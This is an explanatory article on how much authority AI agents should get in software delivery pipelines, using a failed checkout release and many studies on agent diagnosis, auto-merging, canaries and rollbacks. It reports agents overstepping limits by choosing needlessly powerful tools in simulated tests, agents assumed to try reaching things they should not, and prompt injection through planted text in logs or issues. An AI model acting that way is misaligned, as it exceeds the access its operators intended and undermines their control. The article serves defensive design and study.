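# Read-only analysts and autonomous actors: how much authority AI agents should have in software delivery

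## The delivery pipeline and what an agent can be allowed to do in it

Software delivery is the work of getting a change in a program's source code into the running service that customers use. Most of this happens in a delivery pipeline, also called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which is a chain of automated steps that takes the change from the repository, where a team keeps its code, to running software. People still make some decisions along the way, such as whether a change is good enough to join the main code, and the pipeline follows fixed rules for the rest.

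Vendors now sell AI agents for these pipelines. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, for example to read a log or open a pull request. Some agents only read and report, while others can merge code, deploy a release or return a service to an earlier version. How much an agent should do without asking anyone depends on what is at stake at each step of the pipeline.

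### One change, from pull request to rollback

Suppose an online shop has a checkout service, the program that takes customers' payments. A developer on the checkout team rewrites the code that communicates with the payment provider and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the main code. To do this, the developer uses a credential, which is a token, key or role that lets its holder perform certain operations. At this stage the credential is the developer's own account on the code host, but the credential in use changes several times before the code reaches a customer.

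On GitHub, the code-hosting service, tests start automatically as a job in the automation system GitHub Actions, and every job gets an access token. A test job mostly needs to read the code, but under the permissive default described in GitHub's *Automatic token authentication*, its token can also write to the repository's code, issues, packages and deployments. GitHub (2023) judged that default too permissive and made read-only the default for new enterprises and new independent organizations, but did not change existing ones. An older project's test job may therefore still have a token that can change the code under test.

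When the tests pass, a second developer reads the change, approves it and merges it from an account with write access to the repository. A script then turns the merged code into a package and uploads it to storage. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company ships new versions, gives reproducible builds as its first principle. The same source should always produce the same package, so this step requires no decisions. But the build job holds a token for the package store, and anyone who obtained it could replace the package that every later step runs.

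Deployment is when changes reach customers, and in Google's experience new programs and configuration changes trigger a majority of incidents. Many teams add an approval gate at this stage, so that a person or a fixed rule must approve a change before it takes effect. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a gate for which a team can name up to six people or groups as production reviewers. The deployment job cannot read the team's production secrets until one of them approves, though administrators can bypass the gate by default. Other teams do without a gate, and AWS's guidance *Remove manual approvals to practice continuous deployment* lists full automation through to production as an optional practice. GitHub (2021) introduced short-lived cloud tokens that change with each deployment, so teams no longer have to keep a permanent cloud key in their repository settings.

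The shop's release manager approves the new checkout version before going home, and the pipeline starts the rollout at 01:30. It begins with a canary release, which sends the new version to a small share of users so that faults show before they reach everyone. The pipeline uses a fixed rule to compare the canary's error rate with the old version's. If the two are close, the rollout continues. Otherwise, the pipeline pauses and rolls back, or calls a person. In Google's example, a version that fails 20 percent of requests causes errors in 1 percent of all requests when it is released to 5 percent of traffic.

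A canary needs enough traffic for a reliable comparison, however, and hardly anyone is shopping at 01:30. The rule has only a handful of payments to compare and detects no difference, so at 02:00 the pipeline uses the same deployment credential to send the new version to everybody. Payments start to fail at 02:10.

The obvious remedy is a rollback, which returns a running service to an earlier version. The on-call engineer could trigger it once the alarm has woken her, or a fixed rule or an agent could. Any of them would need a credential that can change what production runs, often the same one that deployed the faulty release. The rollback is also risky because the release changed the format in which the shop stores orders, and nobody has checked whether the old version can read the orders that came in after 02:00.

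### How an agent differs from a script

Software already makes decisions in this pipeline, and the canary rule has just promoted a bad release with nobody watching. That rule compares two numbers and takes one of a few actions its author specified. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with tools and credentials that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective. At 02:10 such an agent might read the error log, fetch the pull request behind the release, check the payment provider's status page and conclude that the provider is at fault. If the log were slightly different, the agent might take entirely different steps.

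That freedom is the reason to use an agent. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson on running the company's coding agent Claude Code inside a pipeline, says that scripts handle the fixed steps, while questions that need judgment, such as why the build broke, have traditionally waited for a human. The same freedom makes an agent hard to vouch for. A careful reviewer can work out what a script will do by reading it, but nobody can do that with an agent, so the reviewer has to consider what its tools and credentials allow it to do. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how the company secures agents in its own automation, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not.

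### Four levels of authority

The failing checkout service gives an agent something to do at each of four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | At 02:10 it could |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analyst | Produce text for people or other programs to read | Read the logs and the merged change, and report a likely cause |
| Proposing agent | Prepare a change that it cannot put into effect | Prepare a pull request that restores the old payment code |
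| Gated actor | Carry out a change after an approval for that change | Roll back once the on-call engineer agrees |
| Autonomous actor | Merge, deploy or roll back without approval of each action | Roll back at once and tell the engineer afterwards |

All four exist in real products. AWS's DevOps Agent, which was extended in June (AWS, 2026), acts as an analyst when it reviews code changes for release readiness. Its report includes a recommended action, and AWS's *What's new* lists BLOCK and Deploy with Caution among the possible values. A BLOCK recommendation holds up a release only if a person acts on it or the team has written a script that does.

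GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, lets an agent read the repository and propose changes but not apply them. A separate job with its own permissions checks the proposed changes and opens a pull request, which then waits for a reviewer like any other.

AWS's agent has since gained the power to make changes. Takayama, an engineer who had been following its permission updates, saw only additions to what it could read until that change on August 25, 2026. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a trial of the new power. AWS keeps the extra powers in a separate policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, meant for changes that an operator has approved. Under AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the approval can include the identifier of the one paused tool call it answers. This makes the agent a gated actor, because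 the operator approves a particular change. By late November, according to AWS's *Document history*, the company had extended such actions to GitHub, GitLab and three other outside services.

Anthropic's lesson illustrates the autonomous actor with an agent that works on an insurer's customer portal and has two levels of authority. In production, it needs a release manager's authorization to deploy a version, but it may roll back without asking because the team approved that procedure in advance. In development, it needs no approval for anything it does. A level therefore describes authority over one kind of action in one environment, and asking whether an agent is autonomous is useful only if the question specifies the action.

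Other papers propose similar ladders. In *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), the agent only makes recommendations at the lowest level. At the next, it proposes a rollback and a human approves it. It then gains permission to roll back alone while the new version serves at most 20 percent of traffic. At the top level, it promotes releases under continuous audit and with a kill switch. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, also ends with agents that merge and deploy within a policy, but it grades the levels partly by how much a person still checks. The 2025 ladder's weakness is that it has no separate level for the proposing agent. A gated actor can use a powerful credential as soon as someone approves, whereas a proposing agent has no such credential, so a careless approval given to the agent itself changes nothing.

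Most systems are still at the first two levels, analyst and proposing agent. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) looked at research prototypes and commercial platforms and found agents that write patches or rerun tests but leave the merge to people. They found none that could change the pipeline's own rules without human approval. They call authority over those rules control-plane authority, and authority over a single run or change data-plane authority.

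### Instructions and permissions

Suppose the shop tells its agent to read the checkout logs, summarize what went wrong, and change nothing. That instruction influences what the model tries to do, whereas a permission is a limit that software outside the model enforces regardless of what the model tries. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* makes this distinction for Claude Code, where text in a prompt affects what the agent attempts but not what the program allows.

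An agent may be able to do far more than its task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant whose user wants a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools. If the user has logged in with a broad personal access token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. Parkinson and colleagues judge an agent by its effective authority, which is the set of all operations on all resources that it can cause the system to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. By that measure, an agent with a deployment token and no gate in front of it is an autonomous actor, even if its prompt includes the instruction "change nothing."

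Instructions have some effect on which tools agents choose. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with three modest tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the modest tools returned temporary errors. Six of eleven models turned to a powerful tool too early in more than 30 percent of the tasks. Infrastructure work, the category nearest to a failing checkout service, was among the worst categories. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models with and without an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do. With the instruction, the share of tasks in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point fell from 77.2 to 53.5 percent, and the share for Claude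 Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.9 to 2.0 percent. The share rose slightly for two of the eight models.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would overreach, because the tools were simulated, the tasks were designed to tempt the models, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The test also did not forbid the powerful tools outright. Still, a team that calls its agent read-only is claiming that the agent cannot change anything, and an instruction that works 98 times in 100 does not support that claim.

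Teams also give agents write access without meaning to. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) sort the agents on GitHub into those that triage issues, review code, run inside test and build jobs, or write code, and note that all four kinds commonly receive a GitHub token. GitHub warns that an action, a reusable step in a job, can access the job's token even if the workflow never passes it to the action. By default, everything in the job also shares one trust domain, so an agent that runs alongside a deployment step may be able to read that step's secrets from the machine's environment. The fix can be a single setting. Since September 2026, a customer who connects AWS's agent to GitHub through a custom app chooses read-only or read-and-write access when GitHub creates the app, and that choice does more to determine the agent's level of authority than anything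 in its prompt.

Posting the summary as a comment on a pull request is a write, though a small one, because it changes the project's record, notifies people, and puts text where other agents may read it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as a process with read-only permissions and counts adding a comment or creating an issue among the write operations, which a separate job performs. Even a small write is hard to permit on its own because permissions are coarse. The setting that lets a job create an issue also lets it modify existing ones, as GitHub notes in its primer on Actions, so an "analyst" with a token for posting its findings can rewrite other people's reports too.

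*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several places where a team can narrow an agent's access: the list of tools, the individual call, the call's arguments, the data that comes back, and whatever the agent delegates to a helper. For the shop's analyst, that would mean providing a log reader but no deployment tool, checking that the current step needs the log reader, limiting access to the checkout service's logs, blanking out card details in the results, and giving any second agent it starts no broader access. The analyst is fully read-only if its report goes to a file that the engineer opens. If it posts comments, even through another job, the team has granted it one small write permission and should count it.

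These limits matter most when the agent makes a mistake or someone misleads it. In prompt injection, an outsider places text in material the agent reads, such as an issue or a log line, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream and, as Nakibly and Babo explain, cannot reliably tell them apart.

An agent's blast radius is everything that one wrong or hostile action by the agent could damage. An analyst that reads the checkout logs and writes one file could expose the contents of the logs or mislead a tired engineer who reads the file. Giving the same agent the production credential would put every payment the shop takes at risk.

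## What a read-only analyst contributes

A read-only analyst saves people the work of finding out what is wrong when a build or test fails, when someone opens a pull request, and when the running service breaks.

### Failed builds and tests

A failed build leaves a long log, most of which has nothing to do with the failure. SAP builds its HANA database with pipelines that start other pipelines, so the relevant error may be several levels below the job that a developer sees fail. In *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026), a case study of that system, the model receives the chain of failed pipelines and the log of the lowest failed job. It also receives background information, much of which an experienced colleague would remember but a new one would have to ask for. This includes a description of how the pipelines fit together, instructions for handling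 failures, and the three past failures with the most similar logs, with their causes and fixes.

Read-only analysts do well at diagnosing test and build failures. Google's Auto-Diagnose reads the logs of failed integration tests, which check that several components work together, and posts a short summary in the company's code review system. In *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google*, Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) checked 71 real failures by hand and found that the tool had identified the cause in 90.14 percent of them. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) reports that ByteDance's LogSage reached a precision of over 98 percent on 367 build failures from GitHub and has processed more than a million runs inside the company. Precision is the share of the tool's answers that were right, so it does not count failures the tool could not explain.

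More elaborate designs may not be worth the extra time and money. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues analyzed two real failures from the nightly tests of Westermo, a maker of network equipment, and had six practitioners judge the reports. Over 120 runs, a single agent was faster and cheaper than a coordinated group.

Failed builds are a fairly easy case because the evidence is in a few logs, nothing changes while the agent reads them, and a wrong answer wastes some of a developer's time but does not affect customers.

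### Comments on pull requests

A review agent reads a proposed change and the code around it, then comments on specific lines. Deriv, an online broker, runs AWS's agent on every pull request and gets a verdict of SAFE, CAUTION or BLOCK within minutes. In a testimonial that AWS publishes, two Deriv engineers say that this review used to take hours and sometimes a full day. In one case the agent found a missing database permission that would have caused a silent failure in production.

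A non-vendor study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 54,713 comments that three review agents left in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9 percent of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 percent of Cursor's and 54.8 percent of Codex's.

Those rates are easy to misread because "resolved" means only that someone in the project closed the discussion thread, whether after fixing the problem or just to get rid of it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes closing a thread from applying a suggested edit and from repairing the fault. It cites rates of 73.8 percent for resolved comments at the appliance maker Beko and 7.5 percent for reviewer comments that Google's developers addressed by applying a model's edit. The two companies measured different things, so the gap is weak evidence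 of whose tool is better.

The resolution rate can also understate how often developers accept the agent's advice. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice without closing the thread. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, often because of a constraint the agent could not see. In 67, the agent was wrong.

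Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 (under 7 percent) received a reply. Length may be part of the reason. The agents' comments averaged 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier collection of review comments, and developers were less likely to act on long, complex ones. A ready-made edit attached to the comment was the best predictor that developers would act on it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of review tools that run in GitHub Actions, also found that developers addressed concise, specific comments more often and left many vague ones alone.

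Each comment takes up someone's attention, often that of a project's busiest developers. Among the Copilot comments resolved by the pull request's author, 78.1 percent were resolved by the most active fifth of each project's developers. A team could reduce the number of comments by letting its agent comment only when it can attach an edit, but this would also suppress warnings about design problems that no short edit can fix.

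### One incident from alert to report

Incidents are harder to investigate because the evidence is spread over several systems. Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent for this work. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. In *The Agent that investigates itself* (2026), Microsoft's sanchitmehta describes an incident in the agent's own service. An alert fired because the prompt cache was being used less. This cache stores the processed beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning cost less.

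The agent had access to the service's logs, source code and deployment history. It considered two hypotheses, that the alert was badly defined or that caching really had become worse, and gave each to a separate helper agent so that work on one would not bias the other.

To test the first hypothesis, the agent looked at requests to Claude Haiku, a small model for which the alert showed no cache use. The average request was about 180 tokens long, and Anthropic caches Haiku prompts only if they have at least 4,096 tokens. Those requests could not have used the cache, so that part of the alert was false. The second hypothesis held for a larger model, Claude Opus, whose cache use had fallen from about 70 to 48 percent in a week. The agent compared the drop with the deployment history and traced it to one pull request, which had reordered the parts of the prompt so that requests no longer began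 with the same text.

The agent reported both findings and then, acting as a proposing agent, submitted two fixes.

The agent found the cause by matching a change in a metric to a change in the code. AWS demonstrates the same step on a link-shortening service whose requests have begun to fail. Its agent finds that the database is refusing writes and that a commit that added batch writes went live 47 minutes before the failures started. Within five minutes of the alarm, it posts the commit to the team's chat and suggests either adding database capacity or rolling back.

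A release shortly before a fault is only a lead, because busy teams deploy all day and almost any fault will follow some release. Microsoft's agent had more than timing to go on because it read the change and saw how it would break the cache. At the shop, payments failed ten minutes after the full release, but the payment provider could still have been at fault. A good report would name the line in the new payment code that produces the errors.

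An analyst needs to read widely. Microsoft's team gave its agent a workspace that held source code, operating instructions and notes from past investigations as ordinary files. On unfamiliar incidents, the share of investigations that the on-call engineer judged to have addressed the real cause rose from 45 to 75 percent.

### What faster diagnosis saves

Diagnosis is only one part of an outage. Suppose the checkout failure lasts an hour, divided as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

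| Stage | What happens | Without an analyst | With an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The alarm fires and wakes the engineer | 5 min | 5 min |
| Diagnosis | Someone finds the cause | 30 min | 6 min |
| Decision | The engineer weighs a rollback against the changed order format | 10 min | 10 min |
| Execution | The rollback runs | 5 min | 5 min |
| Verification | The engineer confirms that payments work | 10 min | 10 min |
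| Total | | 60 min | 36 min |

Diagnosis took half of the hour-long outage, so the analyst shortens the outage by 40 percent when it cuts diagnosis time by 80 percent. Even an instant diagnosis would leave 30 minutes. Getting below that requires shortening the other stages, for example by removing the wait for approval.

Customer figures that AWS publishes follow this pattern. Nine teams at Amazon Ads cut investigation time by 58 percent but the average time to resolve an incident by only 33 percent. Blazeclan, a company that runs cloud systems for others, tried the agent on five incidents. The agent found the cause in six minutes on average, yet resolution still took 25 to 30 minutes, down from 45 to 60. (AWS's page calls this a 35 percent improvement, although the ranges imply nearly half.)

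Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, has some of the best results. With the agent, its operations team resolves incidents in a median of 8.5 minutes, and was faster than people working alone in 81 percent of cases. The team puts the agent's accuracy at 84 percent. Megazone Cloud, a Korean cloud company, tested the agent on 28 investigations. The time per investigation fell from around half an hour to about three minutes, but the agent found the right cause in only 66 to 72 percent of cases.

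All these figures come from the vendor, on a page promoting the product, where customers with poor results are unlikely to appear. Some also rest on estimates or expectations. Western Governors University resolved an incident in 28 minutes against an "estimated two hours," and Classmethod, a Japanese cloud company, expects to reach the 89 percent accuracy listed for it. AWS also bills for the agent's working time by the second. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* quotes the cloud economist Corey Quinn joking that invoices rise as repair times drop from hours to minutes.

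### How often the diagnosis is right

Benchmarks offer a more independent check. Researchers deliberately break a test system, so they know the cause, and then let an agent investigate. Most of these systems run on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage their services. Two early examples are AIOpsLab and *ITBench* by Jha and colleagues, both from 2025. Several later benchmarks grade diagnosis separately from repair.

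*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into live systems and uses a language model to grade each written diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 754 broken systems so that every agent sees identical evidence. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) also uses recordings, of 59 incidents, and the agent must list the components at fault.

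| Benchmark | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The agent resolves the incident | 11.4% of reliability scenarios |
| SREGym | The written diagnosis passes the checklist | 72.6% for the best agent |
| Cloud-OpsBench | The agent names the faulty component and the type of fault | 78% and 68% for the best models on two test applications |
| ITBench-AA | The agent names every component at fault, with deductions for extra ones | 47% for the best model in May 2026, 56.2% in late November |

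The scores are not comparable with one another. ITBench-AA is especially strict, because an agent that misses any of the causes gets zero for that attempt. An agent that names the single true cause and one component that wasn't at fault gets half, although that answer would probably still be useful to an engineer. Longer investigations did not help. At the launch in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per incident and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46 percent.

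Newer models have replaced many of those tested, but the problem remains. GPT-5.6 Sol has the top November score on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, a leaderboard that also includes the newer GPT-6 Astra. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on repairs to live systems, and the best setup succeeded 64.3 percent of the time.

Speed is less of a problem. In SREGym, the average time to a diagnosis ranged from about two to eleven minutes across agents, so the six minutes in the checkout example is realistic.

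Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fault. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed 74.5 percent of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 38.5 percent of the problems with new kinds of failure, such as hardware faults. On one of the two applications in Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88 percent of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, which involved poor application performance. Easy faults tend to leave an explicit error message. A team that measures its analyst on everyday incidents may therefore overestimate its accuracy on rare, obscure ones, where the engineer needs the most help.

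### Wrong diagnoses and unread reports

An analyst can be wrong even when no attacker has tampered with what it reads. Clark and colleagues found that all their agents assumed the first plausible anomaly was the cause. When they added harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated component restarting, Claude Code's success rate fell from 72.6 to 62.6 percent. In several runs an agent found evidence of the real fault but discarded it because it did not fit the anomaly the agent was already pursuing. When the real fault was a failing disk, the two agents whose runs they examined blamed the application's error handling every time, and neither proposed checking the disk.

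An agent may also reach a correct answer without enough evidence for it. Wang and colleagues listed the observations needed to establish each cause and checked whether the agent had made them. On the two applications, GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1 and 29.4 percent of all cases, which is close to half of its right answers. An engineer who reads only the conclusion cannot tell whether the agent had the evidence to support it.

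In the checkout example, suppose the engineer believes a wrong diagnosis, chooses and applies a fix, sees that payments still fail, and only then begins her own 30-minute investigation. The outage would last 91 minutes. With an agent that is right 84 percent of the time, Audible's figure, the average outage would be about 45 minutes, and at 70 percent about 53. Below roughly 56 percent, outages would be shorter on average without the agent. If five minutes spent checking the evidence always exposed a wrong diagnosis, the check would shorten the average outage once the agent was wrong more than one time in five. These estimates assume that the wrong fix does no harm, but a needless rollback might leave the old version unable to read the night's orders.

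The recommended remedy can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Fu and colleagues cite another benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

A report helps only if somebody uses it. If the shop's analyst posts the right cause at 02:21 in a channel that nobody watches at night, the outage lasts as long as it would have without the analyst. A high volume of reports makes this worse. Microsoft's engineers could review about fifty of their agent's investigations a week while it was handling ten thousand.

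A team with nobody to read the analyst's report can pass it to another program. The Amazon Ads team has begun to experiment with agents that use the analyst's diagnosis and plan to propose and ship fixes autonomously. The analyst still has no write access, but its mistakes can reach production without anyone reading the report.

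## What is gained when an agent merges, deploys or rolls back

With an analyst's help, the checkout outage lasts 36 minutes, including ten while the engineer decides whether to roll back. An agent with permission to roll back immediately would end the outage after 26 minutes. The analyst saved 24 minutes with read-only access, so the ten minutes saved by adding write access are less than half as much.

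Letting an agent act, rather than only analyze, saves little time during a serious outage because an engineer is usually already working on the problem. It saves far more when work waits in a queue, as pull requests often do. Merging, deploying and rolling back also require different judgments, and some are easier to undo than others.

| Action | Wait it removes | Judgment it needs | How far a team can undo it |
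|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Hours or days in the review queue | Whether the change is correct and wanted | Easily, until the code is live or other changes build on it |
| Deploy | The time until someone approves the release | Whether the new version works on real traffic | Traffic can return to the old version in minutes, but failed payments and newly written data remain |
| Roll back | Minutes while an engineer decides | Whether the release caused the fault, and whether the old version can still run | By deploying the newer version again, unless the old one has mishandled data in the meantime |

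### Merging

Vercel, a web hosting company, keeps its website, documentation and customer dashboards in one large repository. Pull requests there used to take an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026, describes how the company shortened the wait. A model reads each change, quotes evidence from the edited lines and labels the change low or high risk. Ordinary code then approves the low-risk changes. The model is supposed to label changes to payments, authentication, data integrity, security or infrastructure as high risk, which means a person must approve them. A change to 100 or more files always goes to a person, whatever its label.

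The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. This is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. At the reviewed group's rate, we would expect two or three reverts among 671 changes, and would see none about 7 percent of the time. Engineers also chose which changes to send for review, so the reviewed ones may have been harder.

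The labels are also imperfect. The model marked 93 percent of data-integrity changes as high risk, so the other 7 percent could merge without review unless another rule required it.

This system would not have helped the shop. The checkout change rewrote payment code, so it should have gone to a human reviewer, and a human reviewer did approve it. Similarly, the only rollback connected to an incident during Vercel's trial involved a change that the model had flagged as high risk and a person had then approved.

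Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets models review the code itself. The company's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a set of agents that each check one aspect of a change, such as whether it matches its description. The system does not approve large changes, but it now approves over 19 percent of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases with no human reviewer. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes written by Claude reached production this way.

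Intercom reverted none of the roughly one hundred changes in its pilot, but a sample that small is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 3 percent. The article also reports that the company reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written backend changes and 5.39 percent of human-written ones. These rates compare code written by AI with code written by humans, regardless of who approved it, so they are not evidence that AI approval is as good as human approval.

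A team can easily reverse a merge while the code is only in the repository. At Intercom, however, merged code is running in production 12 minutes later on average, so an agent that approves merges there is in practice approving deployments.

Other companies are adopting automatic approval. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot can now approve changes as well as comment on them. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes two similar systems. Meta's RADAR merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a model's review, and GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the maintainers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub, found no human reviewer on 54.5 percent of 268 merged agent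 pull requests from July and August 2026. Agents did not necessarily merge these themselves, since a developer may have looked over the work and merged it without leaving a review.

Automatic merging is older than any of these systems. Bots such as Renovate open a pull request when one of a project's libraries has a new version, and they can merge it once the tests pass. Teams often allow this only for small updates, because the bot relies on little more than the version number and the test results. A model could also read the library's release notes and the code that calls the library, and notice a conflict that no test covers. Intercom's reviewer found such a conflict in an old one-line change to on-screen text, where the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A human reviewer would probably have missed the contradiction.

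Models can also extend this older automation to changes that are hard to script. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a system in which engineers write a prompt, an agent edits the code and a model judges the result.

### Deploying

A deployment waits for someone to approve it and then for evidence from the canary release. An agent can remove the wait for approval but not the wait for evidence, because the evidence comes from customers' requests.

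Fixed rules have long been able to make the decision at the end of a canary release. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* presents a tool, built with Netflix, that can promote or fail a canary automatically or ask a person. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the calculation. The tool collects the same metrics, such as error rate and response time, from the canary and from a baseline that runs the old version. For each metric, a statistical test called the Mann-Whitney U test checks whether the two sets of readings differ by more than chance would explain, with 98 percent confidence. A metric passes if the test finds no significant difference in the direction that matters. The score for a group of metrics is then

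score = 100 × (metrics that passed) / (metrics counted)

The final score is a weighted average of the groups, and the release goes ahead if it reaches the team's pass mark.

If the shop compares ten metrics in a single group and only the payment error rate gets worse, the score is 90. Argo Rollouts, a tool for gradual releases on Kubernetes, can act on Kayenta's scores, and an example in the Argo Rollouts documentation sets the pass mark at 90. With that setting, a release that breaks payments would go out to everyone. The team can prevent this by marking payment errors as critical, because a large enough change in a critical metric sets the score to zero.

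Sparse or noisy data can also let a bad release through. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23 percent and the canary passes despite a 20 percent limit, because the readings vary too much for the test to give a confident result. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 readings per metric in each run and suggests starting with a three-hour canary. The shop's canary ran for half an hour in the middle of the night. A model might have detected that there were too few payments to judge the release, but a simple rule requiring a minimum number of payments before promotion would have too.

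Such rules already catch many bad releases. CloudKitchens, which processes food-delivery orders, built its own canary system, which uses statistical tests rather than a language model to make decisions. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that it blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. An agent that deploys should therefore have to outperform a good canary rule, which is harder than outperforming a person watching a dashboard.

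Dauginis and Chen also describe cases that their metrics handled badly. If a release deletes an endpoint (an address to which other programs send requests), the canary has no readings to compare with the baseline's, and the rule cannot distinguish a mistake from a planned migration. A model could read the pull request to find out. In other cases, a new data format made the canary look healthier than the old version because only the canary could read it. CloudKitchens addressed both problems with another fixed check, which follows important operations through all the services involved.

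A model's judgment is probably most useful when the metrics are ambiguous. Unreliable metrics caused many needless rollbacks at CloudKitchens, so the company now lets only proven checks trigger a rollback, while less mature ones page an engineer. An agent could investigate those pages first. Google designed its canary service to avoid ambiguity. According to *Canary analysis* (2018), the service returns PASS or FAIL, with no confidence score, so that the rollout tool can act on the result.

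There is little evidence on agents that make deployment decisions alone. The most detailed comes from a case study in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, in which an agent reads the canary's metrics and proposes to promote, pause or roll back the release. A separate policy program allows a rollback without human approval if the new version is still a canary and the agent's stated confidence is above 0.8. The trial ran for eight weeks on a web dashboard, and the agent could act alone, within limits, only in the last four. The paper reports the results twice, with different numbers.

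| Measure | Before and after, in the paper's table | Before and after, in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Time from code change to production | 4.8 to 3.6 hours | 5.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Deployments per day | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Releases that caused a failure | 8.5 to 5.9% | 9.8 to 6.1% |
| Average time to recover | 65 to 48 minutes | 72 to 41 minutes |

The paper illustrates a design but does not establish that it has a benefit. It describes its results as "production-like but anonymized/simulated." The table states that the failure rate fell by 26 percent, but its own figures give a fall of 31 percent. The trial also never reached the stage at which the agent promotes releases by itself.

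### Rolling back

A rollback restores the old program but not the old data. If the shop's old checkout version cannot read the new order format, a rollback would let customers pay again, but the shop could not open the orders it took just before payments failed.

Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says that the most common reason for not being able to roll back is a protocol change, meaning a change in how programs store or exchange data. In one of its examples, a new version starts compressing the data it saves. After a rollback, the old version tries to read the compressed data as ordinary text and fails. arc42's *Canary deployment* notes that the same problem can occur after a canary is withdrawn, because traffic returns to the old version immediately but the data the canary wrote remains in shared storage.

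The metrics can point to the wrong version. In the talk *Escaping Version Skew*, OpenAI engineer Ostrow (2026) describes a deployment during which errors climbed. Servers with the new version were writing data to a shared cache, a store of recently used data, and servers with the old version could not read it, so all the errors came from the old version. Rolling back increased the errors because it brought back more old servers while the unreadable data was still in the cache. An agent that had learned to roll back whenever errors rise during a deployment would have made this incident worse.

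A rollback can also remove good changes. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's use of AI in operations, calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. When a team merges dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove a security patch merged since then. The paper recommends switching off only the faulty feature, or having an AI write and deploy a targeted fix. Both avoid undoing other people's work, though the fix may introduce another fault.

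The engineer uses those ten minutes to check whether a rollback is safe. Suppose an unsafe rollback would add two hours to the outage and her check would always catch it. Skipping the check would then save time on average only if fewer than one rollback in twelve were unsafe.

Amazon does much of this checking before the release, through a two-phase deployment. The shop's first release would read both order formats but still write the old one. The team would confirm that every server had this release, then wait, usually for a few days, before deploying a second release that writes the new format. If payments then failed, the shop could safely return to the first release, but not to any earlier version.

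Amazon also rehearses the rollback in a test environment. It installs the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then rolls back to the old one. AWS's *Ensure backwards compatibility for data store and schema changes* recommends the same test to customers.

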